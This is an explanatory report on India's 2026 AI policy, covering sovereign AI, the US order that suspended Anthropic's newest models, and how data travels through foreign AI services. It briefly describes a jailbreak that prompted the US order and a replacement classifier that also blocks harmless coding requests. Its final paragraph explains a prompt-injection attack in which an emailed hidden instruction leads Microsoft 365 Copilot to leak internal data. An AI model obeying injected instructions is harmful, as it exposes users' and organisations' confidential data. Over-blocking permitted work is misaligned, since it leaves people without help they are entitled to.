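# Sovereign AI, data transfer and open-source models in India's AI strategy of October 2026

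## What the government announced in October 2026

India has no single law on artificial intelligence. The government spends public money on computing power and Indian-made models, and it governs the use of AI mostly through the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the rules under it. On 8 October 2026 the minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Around the same time officials warned that using foreign models can send Indian data abroad, favoured open-source models, and cited a projection that AI could add $1.7 trillion to the economy by 2035. They also called for "strategic autonomy", the ability to keep choosing one's own course when a foreign supplier or government changes its terms. These ideas are commonly grouped under the term "sovereign AI", which means AI whose chips, data, model or operation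 a country controls to a stated degree.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. The IndiaAI Mission is the central government's programme for shared computing power, datasets and Indian models. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026) gives its budget as ₹10,372 crore, or about ₹104 billion (a crore is ten million).

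### The speech of 8 October

Vaishnaw was speaking in New Delhi at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a study of what AI means for developing economies. Nayak (2026) reported in *Ashwini Vaishnaw Launches World Bank’s WDR 2026 on AI in New Delhi* that the IndiaAI Mission and MeitY organised the event with the Bank. The Bank's economists hold that developing countries can benefit from AI without building trillion-dollar, all-purpose models, but that they have to adapt AI to local languages and institutions rather than just import tools.

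The minister promised a consultation paper, which a ministry uses to set out a problem and invite comments before it drafts rules or a bill. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), Vaishnaw described the paper as the basis for later regulations. The caption under his photograph in the same article overstated his promise as "draft AI regulations within 30 days".

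He put safety first. He also dwelt on deepfakes (synthetic video, audio or images that pass for real), according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He called them a nuisance that can cause huge problems in society and said their quality was improving quickly. He also listed cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skilling (training workers and students for jobs that AI changes) and making sure that no section of society is left behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* gives much the same list. Other speakers raised the transfer of data abroad, strategic autonomy and open-source models, which are on neither list.

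On 8 October, Vaishnaw gave MeitY a month to produce the paper, telling the audience that he would "request the department" to do so. His wording suggests that he had not yet issued the instruction and that MeitY had no finished draft.

### What "techno-legal" means

Vaishnaw calls his approach "techno-legal". He argued that a law alone cannot regulate AI, that the government must also bring in technical solutions, and that industry must do much of the work.

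An existing Indian rule shows how the legal and technical parts fit together. In February 2026, the government amended its information technology rules to put stricter duties on online platforms, The New Indian Express reported. Platforms must now remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. But the three hours start only after someone has found the fake, and by then millions of people may have watched it. Finding it sooner requires technical tools, such as software that detects manipulated video, or a hidden mark that the generating tool writes into each file so that platforms can recognise it. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) mentions government projects under way on deepfake detection, privacy-preserving AI, bias and risk assessment, all part of the "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar of the IndiaAI Mission.

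On 31 October, MeitY released another tool of this type, a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. S Krishnan, the ministry's secretary and most senior civil servant, unveiled it, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) describes the purpose as wider access to good datasets without loss of privacy, intellectual property or institutional control. Suppose a hospital has scans that would help a developer train a diagnostic model. A technical framework is meant to let the training go ahead while the hospital keeps control of the scans, reducing the misuse that a law would otherwise have to punish.

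Industry's role is less clear, because reports of the speech differ. Business Standard quoted the minister as saying that the bulk of the regulations "will have to be undertaken by the industry", while the Free Press Journal reported him as saying that the bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry. The second version fits ordinary regulation, in which the state sets a duty and companies pay to meet it, as with the three-hour rule. The first could mean that companies write and enforce their own standards, with the law in a secondary role. The difference would matter to a deepfake victim, but both phrases come from press reports of one speech, so neither is strong evidence of what the government intends.

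The government can also act through its own purchasing, which needs no new law. Vaishnaw said it would select a panel of companies and startups, and only those on the panel could bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. In the same speech, he announced purchases of GPUs, the chips that most large models run on.

### From guidelines to a law

Eleven months earlier, the ministry had taken a different approach. It released its India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). (IANS dates the release to "earlier this year", meaning 2026, which looks like a mistake because EconoTimes reports that the government described the guidelines to Parliament in December 2025.) Guidelines of this sort carry no penalties. The document contains seven principles and recommendations in six areas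 of governance. The ministry recommended reviewing existing laws for gaps on liability, data protection, copyright, content authentication and the misuse of generative AI. It also proposed an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute. In 2026 MeitY set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body that coordinates AI policy and appears to be the proposed AI Governance Group under a longer name.

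The government argued in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 19 December 2025 that India could rely on existing laws and the regulators of individual industries, and did not need a single law across all sectors at that stage. There is a reasonable case for this. A banking regulator can recognise a bad credit decision whether a clerk or a model makes it, and a general statute on a fast-moving technology may be out of date before the courts have interpreted it. The weakness is that no industry regulator is the obvious one to deal with some problems, such as a faked video of a private citizen or a chatbot that worsens somebody's mental illness. Both kinds of harm were on Vaishnaw's list in October.

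On 4 July 2026, Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026) reported that Krishnan thought existing laws had dealt with the first problems of AI but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed. Two weeks later, Krishnan said the United States had been the loudest voice against regulating AI but was now regulating access to certain frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In the same interview, published in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he asked for a "well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation, and warned that designing it would take some time. India was exchanging views with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative whose members discuss AI infrastructure and access to computing power. Rediff's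 *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that he again raised the need to consider an AI law in early August.

The 8 October announcement was a smaller change in policy than it appeared, but the minister went further on 23 October. At the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, he argued that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). On 8 October, he had reportedly spoken of regulations and a regulatory framework. A ministry can change the rules under an existing Act by itself, as the government did in February, while a new law has to pass through Parliament.

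EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not explain why the government had changed its mind. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no obligations for them. He wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses. He also urged the countries with the three or four strongest AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

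### The missed deadline

The consultation paper was due by 7 November, thirty days from 8 October. By 23 October the minister was promising it only in the "coming weeks". It had still not appeared on 6 December, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported those developments as the ministry's only reason. The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption, but that may be the journalist's context and not part of MeitY's explanation.

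The reason is believable, since Krishnan had said in July that the law has to keep pace with the technology and that this is hard to do. But the same reason would apply at any later date the ministry picks, because advanced models will keep developing. Until the paper comes out, the public knows only which subjects Vaishnaw listed, not what the government will propose on them.

### Who said what

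Much of the coverage mixed statements from several speakers. The news agency ANI's dispatch of 8 October, reproduced in Webindia123's *PM has given guidance to democratise technology* (2026), names only Vaishnaw in its headline. Halfway down, it switches to Krishnan, who was talking to reporters on the sidelines of the same event. ANI directly quoted his warning that proprietary models bring a risk that data moves abroad and a risk that the models learn from what Indians give them. It paraphrased his remark about strategic autonomy and his statement that the government was working to build the entire AI ecosystem in India while balancing domestic technology against existing global models.

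The Prime Minister figures in the dispatch only at second hand, through Vaishnaw's remark that Narendra Modi wants technology democratised.

The World Bank's advice on open models could also be mistaken for the Indian government's. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the Bank's report, urged developing countries at its launch to adapt open-access models locally, according to Nayak's paraphrase. Indian officials have expressed a similar preference.

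On 9 November, Business Standard reported that the government may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to put Indian models first and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems. Such a request would matter much more to those sectors than anything in the October speeches, but the newspaper reported it only as a possibility, and it is not yet policy.

### One file and two kinds of model

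Krishnan warned about "proprietary" models. Suppose, for example, that a ministry official asks a chatbot to summarise a forty-page file.

The chatbot is an interface to a model. The core of the model is its weights, billions of numbers that the developer set during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the model became good at predicting the next piece of a text. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model.

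When the official presses enter, software splits the file into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each into numbers. A computer then combines these numbers with the model's weights through a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Inference does not change the weights, so the model does not learn from the file by summarising it. It would learn from the file only if the developer kept it and used it in a later round of training.

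The multiplications have to take place on a machine that holds the weights, and the two kinds of model differ in who can hold them. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights and lets others use them only on its own terms. The ministry therefore sends the file to servers that the developer runs or approves. It does this through an API, the interface by which software sends requests to a model on someone else's machines, and the summary comes back the same way. The ministry never holds the model and cannot examine it.

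Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them, though the licence may set limits. The ministry's engineers copy the weights once onto a server in the ministry's own data centre, and after that the file doesn't have to go beyond that server. Somebody has to pay for the server, because a large model needs more than an ordinary office computer. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes before it processes any text.

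Officials often call open-weight models "open-source". Strictly, an open-source model is released with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study, change and share it. Many open-weight models don't meet that definition, but this doesn't affect where the official's file is sent.

An open-weight model also does not guarantee that the file stays in India. If the official uses one through a chatbot that a company runs abroad, the file leaves the country just as it would with a proprietary model. A proprietary developer can also run its model on rented servers in Mumbai while keeping control of the weights and the terms of use. If it changes those terms or closes the API, the ministry can lose its summaries that day, whereas it can keep using open weights it has already downloaded.

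## Strategic autonomy and the loss of access to US models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone, including users in India, until 1 July. Indian officials were already discussing strategic autonomy before the order, and the outage is the clearest example so far of the risk they had in mind.

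### What Krishnan means by strategic autonomy

In June, shortly before the US order, MeitY's secretary, S Krishnan, argued at a Delhi think tank's event that a market as large as India's, and as reliant on devices, needs "some degree of strategic autonomy", according to Biometric Update's *India pushes for strategic autonomy in biometrics, DPI and AI*. India already required telecom operators to buy equipment from government-approved suppliers and barred government departments from buying uncertified surveillance products. Krishnan said India might have to extend this approach to AI. He also mentioned kill switches, which let someone shut a device down remotely.

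In a fuller account on 4 August, carried by Rediff, he said India should build enough capability of its own in the key parts of AI, buy from several sources, and avoid depending too heavily on any one supplier or country. He said it should also stay inside trusted global supply chains.

Buying from several suppliers protects a customer only if they don't all fail together. An Indian bank with contracts at two American developers is protected if one goes bankrupt, but a decision in Washington could cut off its access to both. This was a real possibility in June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Anthropic's models were restricted, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. To guard against government restrictions as well as supplier failure, a bank needs suppliers in more than one country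 or a model it can run itself.

India can seek strategic autonomy without making every component itself, which Krishnan said in September would be unrealistic, according to Prokerala's *India needs 'mutually assured disruption' strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). He wanted India to be able to keep operating if foreign supplies stopped, and to become so important to some supply chains that other countries could not do without it. He called this "Mutually Assured Disruption", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The idea is that a country would hesitate to cut India off if doing so also hurt its own industry.

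India's importance to American companies might deter a government that wanted to put pressure on India. It would have done little to prevent the June order, because the order applied to all foreigners and was not aimed at India. At most, that importance might have helped India get an exemption sooner.

Krishnan sounded less flexible in July, when he said there was "no other option but to build domestic capacity" in AI. He was releasing a report on digital threats to banks and insurers at the time, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a country can decide that it must have its own models, data and computing power to defend its banks and still import most of the chips.

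Nirupama Rao, a former foreign secretary, thinks autonomy is too modest an aim. *India's AI Strategy* (2026), a dispatch from the news agency IANS, quotes her call for "strategic agency", meaning the ability to shape options and standards and to make choices that others have to take seriously. She accepts that India will depend on others and wants it to manage that dependence through varied partnerships and stronger research at home. Her position is close to Krishnan's in practice, since he too wants India to have something that others need. They differ mostly in emphasis, as Rao puts influence first while Krishnan starts from the danger of being cut off.

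Krishnan also prefers "strategic autonomy" to "sovereign", which he said in August "has a particular context". He still sometimes uses the older word. He told NDTV that many people had advised India to use open-source models and focus on applications, but that the government had concluded it needed "sovereign capacity in building models" in some areas.

Sovereign AI refers to what a country controls, while strategic autonomy refers to what it can still do after a supplier withdraws. India could own a model outright and still depend on a foreign supplier if that model were too weak to replace the foreign one its hospitals use. It could also use foreign models every day and keep a good deal of autonomy if it had a tested replacement ready.

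### The layers of sovereign AI

There is no global consensus on what sovereign AI means, as IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra (2026) noted in an interview with the policy researcher Maya Sherman. Most Indian writers on the subject divide it into layers. Shrivastava (2026) lists chips, cloud infrastructure, data, models and applications, and asks how much control over them a country can afford. ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) argues that the model, which gets the most press coverage, is the easiest layer to build and the least decisive.

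A buyer can assess who controls an AI system by looking at six layers: chips, the data centre, the model, the data, day-to-day operation and the governing law. For each layer, the buyer can ask who can switch it off, who can change it and who can read the data.

India's AI depends first on chips, because everything else runs on them. A GPU already in an Indian data centre normally keeps working if the United States bans further shipments, so a ban takes effect slowly, as demand grows and old chips wear out. The manufacturer doesn't ordinarily see the data its chips process, but it writes much of the software that drives them and can change that software in later versions. India has already come close to a limit on supply under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have left it outside the group of countries with the freest access to advanced chips. The US Commerce Department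 rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) calls hardware the hardest gap in India's position.

The company that runs a data centre can lock a customer's account or turn off the machines. Its administrators may be able to read the data on them, and it decides when to replace hardware and system software. Two Indian public services, the document store DigiLocker and the airport face-recognition system Digi Yatra, run on Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Biometric Update. In July 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from Nayara Energy, a Russia-backed refiner in India, because of sanctions. *Why India Wants Sovereign AI Assets* (Shaikh, 2025) treated the withdrawal, which involved no AI model, as a warning about foreign infrastructure in general.

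Whoever holds a model's weights controls the model. The developer of a proprietary model can withdraw it or replace it with a new version under the same name, while a downloaded model stays the same until its holder changes it. Weights cannot read or send files by themselves, so the risk to data comes from the people and software running the model.

The data layer includes the material used to train a model and the files that users later give it. The owner of a dataset can withhold it from the next model but cannot easily remove it from a finished one. Anyone who stores a user's file in readable form can read, copy, alter or delete it.

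Operation means starting the servers, checking the logs and installing updates. If India owns a data centre but a foreign contractor runs it, the contractor's staff can stop the service and change the software, and may be able to read the data.

The governing law matters because a government can order a company to do any of these things, and it can usually do so if the company is based in its territory, even when the servers are elsewhere. On 2 December, experts at a roundtable in New Delhi discussed whether a foreign service could count as sovereign if India controlled how it ran, according to Prokerala's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India*. The answer depends on whether the provider's home government could still order the service to stop.

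### Four ways to run a model

The table applies the three questions to four arrangements an Indian ministry might choose. It leaves out the Indian government, which in all four cases can give orders to an operator in India.

| Arrangement | Who can switch it off? | Who can read the data? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model through an API | The developer, or the US government by ordering the developer to act | The developer, and possibly the cloud company it uses | The developer |
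| US model hosted in an Indian data centre | The developer, the data centre's operator or the US government | The operator, and the developer if the set-up allows it | The developer |
| Chinese open weights on Indian servers | The Indian operator; the Chinese developer can only withhold later versions | The Indian operator | The Indian operator, within the licence |
| Indian model on Nvidia chips | The Indian developer or operator; the US government can restrict new chips | The Indian operator | The Indian developer |

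Hosting an American model in India is the arrangement most likely to disappoint, because the developer remains subject to American law, although data can travel a shorter distance. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to the two models on AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Foundry service and Anthropic's own platform. The US order was based on the user's nationality, so moving the server to Mumbai would not have helped.

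Chinese open weights and an Indian model would give India almost the same protection against a supplier cutting off access. A developer loses control of its weights once it has published them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If the ministry ran the Chinese weights on Nvidia chips, both options would also share a dependence on Nvidia hardware. The Indian model differs in that an Indian team chose the training data and decides what the next version will be. ThePrint reported that Sarvam, the company the government picked to build a national model, used government computing power to train the two models it released in February 2026 on Indian languages.

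### How the two models went offline

Indian concern about access predates Fable 5. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and as of May only a small group of American companies could use it. TechRepublic cited a report by the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, which said that India was seeking access and that its finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had called the challenge "unprecedented".

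Anthropic released the next generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 pm on Friday in Washington, which was almost 3 am on Saturday in India. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, imposed a licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a government licence to export or transfer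 either model to any foreign person in the world. Anthropic had no such licence, so the requirement amounted to a ban that night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

Americans also lost access, though the order did not require it, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company's other models kept working throughout, so an Indian firm that had started using Fable 5 could go back to an older one, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

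Officials acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out conflicting accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had uncovered a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find.

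Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in support of that view. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same weaknesses. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result, though researchers at the Commerce Department agreed that its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Indian customers could not use the models while the two sides argued, so it made little difference to them who was right.

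On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter by Mayer Brown's dates, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second. It let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. About 100 of them got access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The letter did not change access for users of Fable 5.

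The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day, a little under three weeks after switching it off. Access to Mythos 5 was restored less fully. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access for its partners, including those outside the United States. According to a one-line update on 1 July, access to both models was back, but the update did not list which foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

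Fable 5 was also different when access returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An Indian software company that relied on Fable 5 therefore got back a slightly different product after negotiations between Anthropic and the US government.

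### Why a foreign user's question counted as an export

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical knowledge. US rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Model weights fit these rules fairly well. But API customers never receive the weights, as Rozenshtein notes, so a control on the weights alone would not have affected an ordinary user in Bengaluru. The June order affected such users because it treated access to the running model as an export.

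This departed from the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which, according to Mayer Brown, said that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. One of the two provisions the department relied on in June concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to Indians, Canadians and everyone else. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to say that the department's rules cover a user who sends a question and gets an answer. The department's best argument may be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a very large number of another model's answers. The essay doubts that this is enough, because under the department's rules the mere possibility of obtaining a technology does not count as its release.

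On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clear power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

The order's weak legal basis offers an Indian buyer little reassurance. Anthropic complied within hours, before any court could rule, and a company in its position would probably do the same. If Congress passes the bill, the main legal objection to such orders will largely disappear.

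### India's request and the American reply

India's first response was domestic. Citing The Economic Times, Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that by 15 June the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them. According to the same report, the next phase of the IndiaAI Mission would include more data centres, to keep processing inside India. These may be worth building for other reasons, but data centres alone would not have kept Fable 5 running. They would help only if they hosted models whose weights India could keep.

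Krishnan raised the matter with American officials in Washington while attending a summit of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. On 25 June he told ANI that India had asked how American models could be a reliable source of technology, because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He said the Americans had explained how they would ensure that access was not an issue for trusted partners. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), ANI's dispatch, presents this as a US assurance but quotes only Krishnan.

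Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, was more careful. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) quotes him as promising "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models that would be safe for both countries and other trusted partners. He said the discussions were too sensitive to make public. The quoted remarks do not rule out another sudden cut-off, and a gradual release could also mean India gets a model later than American users.

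The phrase "trusted partners" adds to the uncertainty because it has been used in two ways. Krishnan and Helberg used it for countries, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June, the day after Krishnan spoke, used it for selected organisations, and those that Anthropic described were American. India could therefore be a trusted partner as a country while an Indian power company was still unable to use Mythos 5. The Observer Research Foundation has proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", under which the Indian and US governments would negotiate access to models on defined security conditions. Such an agreement would be more useful to India than a spoken assurance if it named the Indian organisations covered and set a notice period before any withdrawal of access.

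### What the episode proves

The June order showed that a foreign government can cut off Indian users' access to a frontier model without warning and for reasons unrelated to India, a risk that had been partly hypothetical. The developer may be unable to exempt them even if it wants to. Users who had paid and followed the terms of use still lost access.

The loss of access is not evidence that American companies leak or misuse Indian data. Washington was worried about what foreigners could obtain from the models, while Krishnan's warning about data transfer concerns the information Indians enter into them. Neither government accused Anthropic of mishandling anyone's files in this dispute. Anthropic did keep customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, which it said it needed to detect and study jailbreaks. That matters to someone deciding whether to send it a confidential file, but the company had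 made the rule before the order, and the outage provided no evidence about how it used the data.

Losing access to a foreign model and exposing data to its provider are separate risks that need different remedies. If Washington promised never to interrupt service, Indian files would still be on a foreign company's servers, and even if the company promised to delete every file immediately, Washington could still order it to shut the service down. The loss of access in June 2026 is good evidence that service can be cut off, but it does not show that foreign models are unsafe for data.

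### The objection that access returned within weeks

A sceptic could call the episode a brief dispute over a product that had been on sale for three days. Few Indian organisations are likely to have built anything important on Fable 5 by then, and older models were still available. TechRepublic wrote about risks to Indian companies' critical work but did not name a service that had failed. The United States also has reason to avoid long interruptions because, as Rozenshtein observed at the time, a prolonged ban could shake confidence in its AI industry.

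These are fair reasons not to treat the June outage as a catastrophe, but they are a weaker guide to future outages. The damage was small partly because the models were so new, and the same order a year after launch would have disrupted services that had come to depend on them. The outage lasted more than 430 hours, whereas a supplier that promises 99.9% availability can be down for less than nine hours a year. An office that drafts letters with AI could use an older model for three weeks, but a bank that used Fable 5 to screen payments for fraud would need a substitute the same day.

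India also had no visible part in ending the outage. The controls ended after Anthropic trained its new classifier and negotiated with the Commerce Department. In a future outage, the two might take longer to reach an agreement or might not reach one at all.

The American government has meanwhile built a more regular way of controlling model releases. An executive order of 2 June directed security agencies to design a framework under which developers voluntarily submit unreleased models for assessment. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that within weeks the government had used this system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August, but it was still secret in October. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary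 in name only. The think tank leans left and is critical of the administration, but the handling of GPT-5.6 supports its reading. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments among the unresolved questions.

If the US government does most of its checking before release, sudden withdrawals may become rarer and delays in getting new models more common. A delay does less harm to services already running, because nobody has built on the new model yet, but it could do more harm in cybersecurity. From 26 June, selected American infrastructure operators could use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems, while India's banks and power companies had no assurance of getting it. A backup model on an Indian server would protect them against losing a service they already use, but they would still need US consent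 to get the newest American model as early as their American counterparts.

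## What happens to data sent to a foreign AI model

Krishnan warned in October that using proprietary models could send Indian data abroad and let the models learn from it. A bank or ministry can largely prevent the models from learning from its data by signing the right contract. The risk of sending data abroad is harder to remove and covers several different dangers.

### Official instructions before and after the warning

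On 29 January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools and apps, including ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek, on office computers and devices because they put the confidentiality of government data and documents at risk. The ministry did not distinguish between free accounts and business contracts. Its instruction covered only office devices, although an official who uploads a photo of a document from a personal phone exposes it just as much.

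It is unclear whether the instruction still applies. AllMind's *Red flags in Govt*, an automated summary of an Indian Express report from late 2025, describes the instruction as a ban on foreign AI tools and an example of the government's growing concern about data security.

Officials may now go further with a possible request to critical sectors, reported by Business Standard in November, that could cover both state and central departments. Some in the defence sector are already developing "air-gapped" models, which run on machines not connected to outside networks. The newspaper said the aim was to rely less on foreign technology and did not mention data transfer. The AI chapter of the Government of India's Economic Survey lists openness to cross-border data flows among the things its proposed data framework has to balance, so the government is not against sending data abroad in general.

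### A loan file on its way to the model

*India's risky AI dependence*, a Navhind Times column by the retired brigadier Anil Pereira, gives the example of a banker in Mumbai who asks an AI assistant to summarise a confidential loan file. Such a file might contain the applicant's tax number, two years of bank statements and the loan officer's private doubts about the collateral.

The officer types a question and attaches the loan file. Before anything leaves the bank, the bank's security software can read it, and so can some browser extensions. The chatbot's software uploads the file, extracts the text and places it alongside the question. It usually adds the earlier messages in the conversation, because the model keeps no memory between requests. If the officer asks five questions, the loan file may go through the model five times.

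The file is then encrypted and sent over the internet. An eavesdropper can see that someone at the bank is using ChatGPT and roughly how much data they are sending, but cannot read the text. This encryption ends at the provider's servers, or at those of a network company that handles the provider's traffic.

Today's models work on readable text, so the provider decrypts the file and holds it in memory while the model runs. In an ordinary set-up, the provider could then read all of it, and the cloud company that owns the machines might be able to as well. Normally no person reads the file, but other software processes it, including classifiers that check for misuse. Some services also keep intermediate results for minutes or hours so that follow-up questions cost less.

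The provider keeps records after it returns the summary. Some contain the text, while others, kept for billing and security, contain only the account, the time, the internet address and the length of the request.

A provider's authorised staff or contractors may later read conversations that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. On consumer services, they may also read samples to improve the product. Google has told Gemini app users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

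The type of account the officer used mostly determines how long the company keeps the text and whether it uses the text to train later models. The table lists the three companies' standard terms at the end of 2025.

| Service | Does the provider train on the text? | How long does it keep the text? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Yes, unless the user switches this off | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
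| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days, to check for abuse |
| Claude, personal account | Only if the user's setting allows it | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic API | No, unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini app, personal account | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
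| Gemini through Google Cloud | No, unless the customer gives permission | Up to 24 hours in a temporary store, with possible further logs to check for abuse |

These retention periods have exceptions. Anthropic, for instance, can keep text for up to two years if its systems flag it as a breach of its usage policy. The terms also change. Until August 2025 Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default, and Fable 5 came with its own retention rule. A bank therefore has to check the terms for the model it uses, and check again when it changes models.

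For the loan file, the difference between a personal account and a business contract matters more than the differences between most providers. This is especially relevant in India, where OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, a consumer plan, in November 2025. An officer who uses Go at work because the bank has bought nothing better sends the file under the weaker consumer terms, and the bank may never find out.

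When the officer deletes the chat, it disappears from the account at once but stays on the provider's systems for some weeks, and a court can order the provider to keep it longer. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until late September. The order covered personal accounts and ordinary API customers, including people in India who had no part in the lawsuit, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement.

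If a provider has trained a model on a file, deleting the file does not remove its influence on the model's weights. The provider would have to retrain the model without the file or use "unlearning" methods, whose results are hard to verify.

Many banks and ministries will never deal with the model's developer. Pereira notes that MeitY's e-governance division has approved six firms, including TCS and NEC India, to bring AI into ministries and states. These firms may run a foreign model inside their own products. Data such as a loan file then passes through at least two companies, each with its own logs and staff, and the bank or ministry has to ask for each company's terms.

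### What an agent can reach

An officer using a chatbot chooses what data to send. If the officer instead uses an agent, a model that can use other software to carry out a task, the agent sends much of the data without the officer selecting it.

Suppose the bank connects an agent to its email and loan database, and the officer asks which borrowers in Pune are likely to miss a payment. The model generates an instruction to search the database. Software at the bank runs the search and sends the results back to the model. The model may then generate instructions to retrieve the borrowers' emails, and after that the branch manager's notes. Answering one short question can send thousands of customers' records to the provider, while the officer may see only the final list of names.

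Such an agent usually works with the employee's own permissions. Many employees can open far more files than they do, because nobody has restricted their access, and an agent can search all of those files in seconds. The services that link an agent to a calendar or a customer database may also belong to other companies, which keep records under their own terms.

Outsiders can exploit this access through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email an employee disguised instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about something related, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the attacker without the employee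 clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

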